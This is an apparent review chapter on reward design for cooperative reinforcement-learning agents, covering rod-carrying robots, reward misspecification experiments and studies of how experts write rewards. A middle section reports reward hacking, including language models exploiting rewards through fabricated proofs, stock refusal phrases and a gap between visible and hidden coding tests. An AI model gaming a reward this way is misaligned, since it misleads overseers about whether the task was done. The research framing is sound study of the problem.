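The finished agents used only camera images. The table shows their success rates, including an additional test without the penalty for failed actions.

| Training | Terminal reward | Terminal reward, no failed-action penalty | Progress reward included |
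|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from images | 0.8% | 2.5% | 58.4% |
| Copied from grid agents | 24.6% | 44.5% | 62.0% |
| Copied, then trained on rewards | 14.5% | 18.6% | 68.6% |
| Grid agents themselves | 56.0% | 66.8% | 76.3% |

Copying raised success from 0.8% to 24.6% under the same terminal reward, so the original collapse was largely a learning failure. The returns also support this conclusion. The grid agents' episodes averaged 139 steps, and if all their failures ran to the time limit, successful deliveries took about 52 steps on average. A delivery of that length without clashes returns about 0.19, far more than the −0.92 for running out of time.

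The agents trained by copying still fell well short of the 58.4% success rate that agents reached with the progress reward and no copying. Part of the gap arose before the copying began, because even with a map, the grid agents succeeded 20 percentage points less often with the terminal reward than with the progress reward. Copying then lowered the success rate by 31 points, because the new agents had to infer from their own narrow views what the grid agents could read from a map. With the progress reward, copying lowered it by only 14 points, and Jain and colleagues do not explain the difference.

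Removing the small penalty for failed actions raised the copied agents' success from 24.6% to 44.5%. Delivery was already the better outcome, so this change probably made the task easier to learn without changing which policy was best. The researchers considered the coordination penalty essential for efficient learning, so penalties can also help.

A good reward and a good starting policy do not guarantee that further training will improve agents. Training with the progress reward improved agents that had first learned by copying, but with the terminal reward, their success rate fell from 19.8% a tenth of the way through training to 14.5% at the end. More training should have helped if the agents could already deliver and delivery earned the most. The penalty for failed actions cannot fully explain the result, since agents trained without it also did much worse than those that only copied.

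Copying left a smaller gap in two other team tasks. In simulated football, teams of three agents trained directly on images scored 0.07 goals per episode with the terminal reward and 0.6 with a progress reward. Agents trained by copying scored 0.63 with the terminal reward alone. In a task where three predators chase faster prey, agents trained directly on images scored −28, even though their reward reflected their distance from the prey, while agents trained by copying scored 48.7. Furniture moving requires the closest coordination of these tasks and had the largest remaining gap, but the tasks also differ in many other ways.

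Each comparison used the same learning algorithm. The improvement came from an easier training environment and perfect information during training, both of which a designer of real robots would have to provide.

### Cars that learn not to merge

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote flawed rewards and trained increasingly capable agents on them. They call the result *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a gap between the reward and what the designer wanted.

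In one of their simulations, cars join a highway from a slip road. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, speeding up when they can and slowing down when they get close to the car in front. A trained policy controls the acceleration of the others. It receives the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly ahead and behind.

The designer wants short journeys but rewards a high average speed, which seems equivalent because faster traffic should arrive sooner. Policies with small neural networks merged their cars onto the highway, as the designer wanted, and slowed the traffic there slightly, while policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged.

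An example with invented numbers shows why stopping earns more. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the slip road. If it merges, all 21 travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 22, and the average across all 21 is 20.95. Over one kilometre, the 20 highway cars save about 4.5 seconds each, or 91 seconds in total. Once the stopped car has been delayed by more than 91 seconds, the average journey takes longer than if it had merged, but the average speed is still higher.

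Merging, like turning the rod, briefly lowers the reward but makes the task possible. A script that merged would score lower than the stopped car under the speed reward, so the test would correctly identify the reward as misspecified. If the designer had trained only small networks, however, both the script and the trained policy would have merged, and the designer would have missed the flaw.

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings. They varied the number of network weights by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting, and measured the true result separately from the training reward.

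| Setting | Flaw in the reward | Did larger networks lower the true result? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic control | Health given too little weight | No |
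| Epidemic control | Political cost left out | Yes, abruptly |
| Atari game | Smooth movement given too little weight | No |
| Atari game | Penalty for shooting added | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes, without a sudden shift |

Five of the nine rewards led to worse results as the networks grew, and in four of these the results dropped sharply at a particular size. The merging policies are an example, since a car either merges or stops. Of the 23 merging policies that one of the researchers could clearly classify, seven were problematic and 16 acceptable. The sharp drops would have been hard to predict from the gradual trends among small networks.

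Larger networks did no harm under the other four rewards. In the Atari game, a plane flies along a river and scores points for destroying enemies. When the reward penalised shooting and encouraged survival, agents with larger networks shot less but flew so much better that they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. A wrong reward can still lead a stronger agent to a better result if the behaviour it encourages also serves the real aim.

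Capabilities other than network size also mattered. Under the Atari reward that gave smooth movement too little weight, larger networks did not worsen the true result, but longer training improved it at first and then worsened it. In a traffic task, giving the policy finer control over acceleration left its reward about the same but made the true result worse. More accurate infection data had a similar, smaller effect in the epidemic simulation.

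Checking early in training whether a reward agrees with the true result may not help either. The two were positively correlated in most settings, including some in which the agents later exploited the reward. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. On the merging task, their best detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

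These experiments support the prediction that stronger learners can make a misspecified reward more harmful, but they do not test whether this happens in a team of separate learners. The flawed behavior was also harder to learn in the merging task than in the rod task. Only larger networks learned to stop, whereas driving a rod straight ahead is among the simplest things a team can learn. With γ = 0.75, weak and strong rod teams would both be likely to jam, so a better learner would do about as badly.

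### Capable models that exploit rewards less

Researchers disagree about whether greater capability generally makes reward errors worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that it does, because a simple score gives the same reward to different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a convincing fabrication, and a more capable model is better at finding the easier one. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that, in one environment, visible reward hacking appeared only in models above a certain size. This threshold resembles the abrupt shifts in traffic.

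However, *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding agents had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. Weak and strong models both passed nearly all the visible tests, but even the strongest did worse on the hidden ones.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, varied both the model and the reward. Their models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the output and strongly encouraged refusals. Another also checked for words from a reference answer. A separate AI model judged whether each response exploited the reward and whether it was better than the response before this training, on a scale of 0 to 10.

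| Reward | Model size | Responses that exploited the reward | Average change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of output only | 2 billion weights | 42.6% | −0.98 |
| Form of output only | 32 billion weights | 18.3% | −0.64 |
| Reference answer included | 2 billion weights | 25.5% | +0.21 |
| Reference answer included | 32 billion weights | 11.9% | +0.22 |

A model 16 times larger, with 32 billion weights, exploited the poor reward less often but still became worse on average. Its responses were worse than before in 54.9% of comparisons. Changing the reward made even the smallest model better on average.

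The same researchers also compared learning algorithms under an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and subtracted 1 for anything else. Among the smallest models, RLOO learned to collect this reward fastest and exploited it in about two-thirds of responses, while GRPO learned slowest and exploited it in about half.

These results suggest that a model with more general ability may rely less on a shortcut because it can do the intended task better. They also suggest that a learner that is better at maximising a flawed reward reaches the shortcut sooner. For the rod team, better sensors or a larger network could make turning more reliable, but neither would correct a reward that favours jamming. The evidence from language models also comes from single models, which had no partner whose actions had to match theirs.

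### Recent tests with teams

Most recent studies of cooperative teams change either the learner or the reward. Nimonkar and colleagues gave every method the same reward for winning and estimated an average 94% probability that ICRL does better than MAPPO. *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025) reports that QMIX did 8.5 times better than independent learners in a warehouse task with sparse rewards, but needed extensive tuning and long exploration. Both results fit the prediction that a stronger learner can fix a learning failure. Urgun and Gungor instead changed the reward and trained every team with MAPPO.

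Papadopoulos and colleagues compared 11 algorithms on a range of cooperative tasks, including one in which two agents earn the most by pushing a large box at exactly the same time. They found that some tasks remain very hard for the leading methods. When every learner fails, we can't tell from the comparison whether the reward or the learning is at fault, and testing scripted agents would be more informative than testing another algorithm.

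A drop in cooperation when agents explore more doesn't prove that the reward is bad either, because exploration can reduce cooperation even when the payoffs stay the same. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied agents that all use the same learned policy. With the payoffs held fixed, cooperation collapsed as the agents explored more. Training remained stable, and the collapse persisted across different learning rates and optimisers. The paper attributes the collapse to the way a shared policy learns while its partners keep changing.

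*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) shows how varying both the reward and the learning algorithm can locate a fault. In one of its environments, three related algorithms broke down numerically in all 135 runs, across three kinds of reward and three learning speeds. The other 13 algorithms did not break down, so the fault lay in those three learners. The comparison with cooperative learning is limited, though, because the agents in these games have partly conflicting interests and the failure was a numerical error rather than a loss of coordination.

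No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary both the strength of the learner and the reward in a fully cooperative task. The older furniture-moving experiment comes closest, with several training methods and three rewards. But delivery was probably the best outcome under all three rewards, so the experiment cannot show what a stronger team does when failure earns a higher reward.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

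A grid version of the rod task would be suitable, because it is small enough for researchers to calculate the best policy under each reward. They could train teams on four rewards:

| Reward | Discount factor per move | Return from jamming | Return from the best delivery | Expected effect of a stronger learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for delivery only | 0.99 | 0 | 0.92 | More deliveries |
| Signed progress | 0.99 | 2.97 | 4.79 | More deliveries |
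| Signed progress | 0.75 | 2.31 | 2.16 | More reliable jamming |
| Signed progress plus 10 for delivery | 0.75 | 2.31 | 3.16 | More deliveries |

The comparison between the last two rewards is the most important. They have the same discount factor and the manoeuvre is equally difficult under both, but the delivery bonus reverses which outcome is best. Comparing only the two signed-progress rewards would be less conclusive, since changing the discount factor can also make learning easier or harder.

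For each reward, researchers would train independent agents, agents with joint exploration, agents with shared sampling, and a single controller for both robots. Ten runs of each combination would total 160 runs, and varying network size and training time would require more. The researchers would rank the learners by return under each reward and record deliveries separately. Some runs should start from a team that can already deliver, so that researchers can see whether training reduces its deliveries.

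If the distinction between the two faults is as useful as it seems, stronger learners should deliver more often under every reward except signed progress at γ = 0.75. Under that reward, a team that starts out delivering should learn to jam, raising its return from 2.16 towards 2.31. If stronger learners still jam after the bonus makes delivery worth more than jamming, the problem is in how they learn. Repeating the experiment with camera images would then show how much of that problem comes from learning to see and coordinate at the same time.

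## Whether designers can tell which steps to reward

Designers usually know which preparatory steps a task needs, but they also have to decide how much to reward each one. Researchers who generate rewards automatically doubt that people can do this well, though few studies have tested designers.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched as 30 people with training in reinforcement learning designed a reward for a single agent. The participants came from four US universities. Eighteen were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, and the rest were master's students and advanced undergraduates.

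The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent's score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry, so drinking raises the score only by allowing the agent to eat.

Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Although all the available algorithms could learn with the score as the only reward, 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties.

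Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it scored as well as the best possible policy. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of the experts wrote a reward that was misspecified for at least some layouts. The layout changed at random with each training run, so participants who trained only a few agents may never have seen the hardest one.

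One participant gave the agent a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This ranking is reasonable, but the policy that earns the most reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids. Even if the agent reaches the food without becoming thirsty, it earns only 2.7 on the way. It then earns 10 by eating for about ten steps and loses about 9 on the thirsty walk back. The round trip earns about 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Staying at the water earns 0.3 on most steps and averages at least 0.18, even with an occasional thirsty step. If the food is only three steps away, the round trip earns about 0.5 per step, so eating is the better choice.

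Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the experts set rewards by judging how good each condition was in itself. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up or that the agent might return to the same condition many times. They consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards. One participant warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward of 0.5 for that condition. The reward failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

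The same habit could easily mislead someone designing a reward for the rod team. Lining the rod up with the doorway is a useful step, so the designer might give the team 0.3 for every step the rod stays lined up. At γ = 0.99, holding it there forever would return about 30, while the progress reward for the best delivery returns 4.79. The team would therefore learn to hold the rod at the doorway instead of delivering it, even though the designer was right that lining it up is useful.

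### Rewards that suit only one learner

Designers usually find mistakes in a reward by training an agent and watching what it does. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had used trial and error to refine their most recent reward. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving, and seven because the agent had found a loophole.

This process can produce a reward that works only with the learner used to test it. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. They tested for this by training Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards for the food-and-water task, changing the discount factor or the learning rate each time.

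One of these rewards gave the agent 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 training runs, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 were not hungry for an average of about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average was about 13,000.

The researchers also ranked all the rewards by the agents' scores in each setting and compared the rankings. The correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean unrelated ones. When they compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards written by the participants, the highest correlation was 0.25, and the others ranged from −0.08 to 0.13.

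These correlations probably exaggerate the problem, because each score was an average of only ten runs and chance differences make rankings look less alike. One reward, for example, scored 232,055 with DDQN, a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks, and 107 with A2C, a policy-gradient method. In 30 further runs, the gap was smaller but still large, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000.

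The experts' own rewards showed a similar pattern. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had earlier tried a reward that scored over 20,000 higher with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN in favour of one that scored 1,031. However, a gap of 20,000 is only 2% of the million training steps, and the test did not use the participants' own algorithm settings, so some of them may have picked the best reward for their own learner.

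Of the 107 rewards tested, the score itself worked best with both PPO and A2C. This supports Sutton and Barto's advice to reward only the goal, at least when the agent can learn from that reward.

### Checking a reward before training

In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox suggests ways to find faults in a reward function without training an agent. He considers the most powerful to be a comparison of two episodes that everyone would rank in the same order. For example, a car that stays parked is better than one that crashes halfway to its destination. Knox and his colleagues made this comparison for nine published self-driving reward functions, and under seven of them the crash had the higher return.

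Another check measures how much risk a reward encourages. The designer picks a bad outcome, a neutral one and a good one, and calculates how likely the good outcome must be before a gamble between good and bad has a higher expected reward than the neutral outcome. For cars, Knox converts this probability into kilometres driven per collision and compares the result with the records of human drivers, including drunk teenagers.

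Knox also recommends calculating how far ahead the discount factor lets an agent look. At γ = 0.99, a reward 229 steps away loses 90% of its value, and a car that acts ten times a second takes those steps in about 23 seconds. He also suggests checking whether the learning algorithm changes the reward. Some algorithms clip large values, so a penalty of a million for a collision could count no more than a reward of 1 for arriving. He advises keeping shaping rewards separate from the true reward and plotting both during training. If the shaped return rises while the true return falls, the agent is learning to collect shaping rewards at the expense of the task.

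Later work turns the comparison of episodes into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of episodes matches a person's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested the score by having 11 practitioners choose rewards to match an expert's preferences, with and without it. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants instead wrote rewards for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The paper concludes that the score can help people design rewards by hand.

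People judge only outcomes in these comparisons, so a reward for delivery alone would pass them all, even if the team could learn nothing from it.

### The penalty for hitting a wall

Zhang and colleagues originally gave their two rod-carrying robots a reward of 1 for getting the whole rod out of the room and 0 otherwise. They expected this to make learning very slow, so they replaced it with 400 for success, −100 if either robot hit a wall and −0.1 for every other step. They based the new reward on the one in Lunar Lander. Booth and colleagues found that 15 of the 24 practitioners they surveyed had also started from someone else's reward.

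Zhang and colleagues warned that with a wall penalty of only 1, the robots might learn to drive straight into the wall. The table shows why, using an episode of up to 1,000 steps and their discount factor of 0.99.

| Outcome | Sum of rewards | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Wander for 1,000 steps | −100 | −10.0 |
| Hit a wall on step 20, penalty 1 | −2.9 | −2.6 |
| Hit a wall on step 20, penalty 100 | −101.9 | −84.4 |
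| Deliver the rod on step 200 | 380.1 | 45.5 |

The warning makes sense only if hitting a wall ends the episode, which Zhang and colleagues imply but do not state. If the episode continued after a collision, the robots would keep losing 0.1 per step, so they would gain nothing from hitting the wall.

Delivery earns the most reward under either penalty, so if the agents crashed because of the smaller penalty, that would be a learning failure, as it would be if they jammed the rod to escape a small step penalty.

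Zhang and colleagues set the penalty for hitting a wall at 1,000 times the penalty for a step because an episode can last 1,000 steps. That matches the undiscounted sum of the step penalties. With their discount factor, however, the penalties for wandering through the rest of a long episode add up to only about 10, so any wall penalty above 10 would have made crashing worse than wandering.

A larger penalty can make the team too cautious, as Knox's risk check shows. Suppose the team is at the doorway with most of the episode left, and any attempt to get through will quickly end in a delivery or a crash. With a penalty of 100, trying is better than wandering only if it succeeds more than 18% of the time. With a penalty of 1,000, the threshold rises to 71%, and a team that is still learning may avoid the doorway. The designer therefore needs a penalty large enough to deter deliberate crashes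 but small enough that the team will still risk accidental ones.

With the chosen reward, robots that learned from each other's experience delivered the rod in 96.6% of 1,000 trials after 30,000 training episodes, compared with about 0.1% for untrained robots. They learned to turn the rod even though turning earned no reward, so in this case the designers did not have to assign a value to that preparatory move. Starting each episode from a random position probably helped, since some starts would have needed little turning.

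All of these robots used versions of Q-learning with neural networks. Zhang and colleagues also tried PPO and DDPG, but neither produced a positive result. The reward may have suited Q-learning better than the other two algorithms, as in the food-and-water experiments, or those two may have struggled with the task whatever the reward. Training them on several rewards would have helped to show which explanation was right.

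### Rewards and penalties for turning

In some box-pushing studies, the reward discourages turning. Rahimi, Gibb and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Various Approaches to Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, add the cosine of the angle turned in each step, minus 0.9, which penalises turns of more than about 26 degrees. Ge and Ji (2024), in *Efficient Training in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, subtract 0.98 instead, which lowers the threshold to about 11.5 degrees.

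| Turn in one step | Cosine minus 0.9 | Cosine minus 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| 10 degrees | 0.085 | 0.005 |
| 20 degrees | 0.040 | −0.040 |
| 30 degrees | −0.034 | −0.114 |
| 90 degrees | −0.900 | −0.980 |

Ge and Ji say their term is meant to discourage excessive rotation. Rahimi and colleagues want to stop the box from spinning constantly while still rewarding the small turns needed to avoid obstacles. The formula gives small turns a positive reward but gives a larger one for not turning at all, so it discourages every turn, including the useful ones.

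These terms are probably too small to matter much. Rahimi and colleagues multiply theirs by 0.05, so turning the box 90 degrees in nine equal steps earns about 0.007 less reward than not turning it. Moving the box one unit closer to the goal, in an area 1,000 units long, earns 0.63. In Ge and Ji's study, each pixel of progress earns 2.5 before weighting, and distance has the largest weight, so half a pixel of progress more than offsets the penalty for even a 90-degree turn in a single step.

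The discount factor was a much bigger obstacle to preparation in the earlier study. Rahimi and colleagues list γ as 0.4, which reduces a reward delayed by four steps to 2.6% of its value. If the rod team used that discount factor with a signed progress reward, it would do best by moving ahead and jamming. A designer who looked only at the rotation term would miss the discount factor, which is the stronger reason not to turn.

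*Scalable, Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Methods Inspired by Stigmergy and Ant Colonies* (2021) describes a box-pushing reward that encourages the agent to bring the box to its destination and to point it toward that destination. Rewarding orientation in this way would help a rod team directly in front of a doorway, but it could mislead a team that first had to steer round an obstacle. Whether to reward or penalize a turn depends on the room's layout and the load's shape, so a rule that works for one task may be wrong for another.

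### Exceptions for a partner who needs help

*Moving Out* gives an agent a progress reward for carrying an object, adds 0.5 for picking one up, and subtracts 0.5 for putting it down outside the goal region. By themselves, these rules would discourage an agent from dropping a small object to help its partner with a heavy one, so the reward design also had to account for what the partner was doing.

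The designers therefore added exceptions. An agent that puts its object down while its partner needs help with a larger one receives an extra 0.5, which cancels the penalty. If it picks up another object while its partner is holding a larger one, it loses 0.5 instead of gaining 0.5. An agent with empty hands can also earn progress rewards by approaching a partner who needs help.

The designers wrote a separate reward rule for one map, where two agents have to carry a rectangular object along a narrow path. This is easier if the agents hold the object's short sides, so the designers rewarded each agent for getting closer to those sides instead of to the object's centre.

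Even with these additions, agents trained with MAPPO completed only 19% of deliveries (counting medium and large objects double), and 16% with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained to copy human players, using a method called diffusion policy, completed 32%, and 26% with unfamiliar partners. This suggests that people may find it easier to demonstrate teamwork than to describe it in a reward, although the two groups also differed in their learning methods and training data.

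The human players sometimes used a plan that the reward did not encourage. On one map, they often moved two small objects first and then returned to carry a medium-sized one together. The reward for approaching the nearest object led the trained agents to start with the medium-sized ones. The agent that did not grab one first then went to help the other. The researchers report that even slight changes to the reward could produce quite different behaviour.

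### Rewards that designers tried and dropped

These examples show that sensible-looking rewards can have unintended effects and that designers sometimes need several corrections. They cannot show how often designers get a reward right the first time, because papers usually describe only the final version and leave out any earlier ones that failed.

The transport studies report little of this process. Rahimi and colleagues simplified their reward for avoiding obstacles after finding that a more complicated version made no significant difference. The *Moving Out* researchers tried rewarding only completed tasks or particular events, but training did not converge reliably. They do not say whether they added the exceptions for helping a partner because they saw agents ignore each other or because they expected the problem. Zhang and colleagues warn about a small wall penalty but do not report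 a training run that used one.

Research on self-driving cars has similar gaps. Knox and his colleagues studied ten papers in detail, and for nine of them they had to ask the authors for missing information about the task or reward. For eight papers, the authors also explained how they had designed the reward, and all had used trial and error.

Published rewards are also a biased sample. Researchers who never find a reward that works may not publish, which makes designers look more successful than they are. But easy successes may also go unreported, because researchers introducing a new learning method have little reason to mention that the first hand-written reward worked. Estimating how well designers choose rewards would require a record of every version they tried, with the learner, its settings and the number of deliveries for each.
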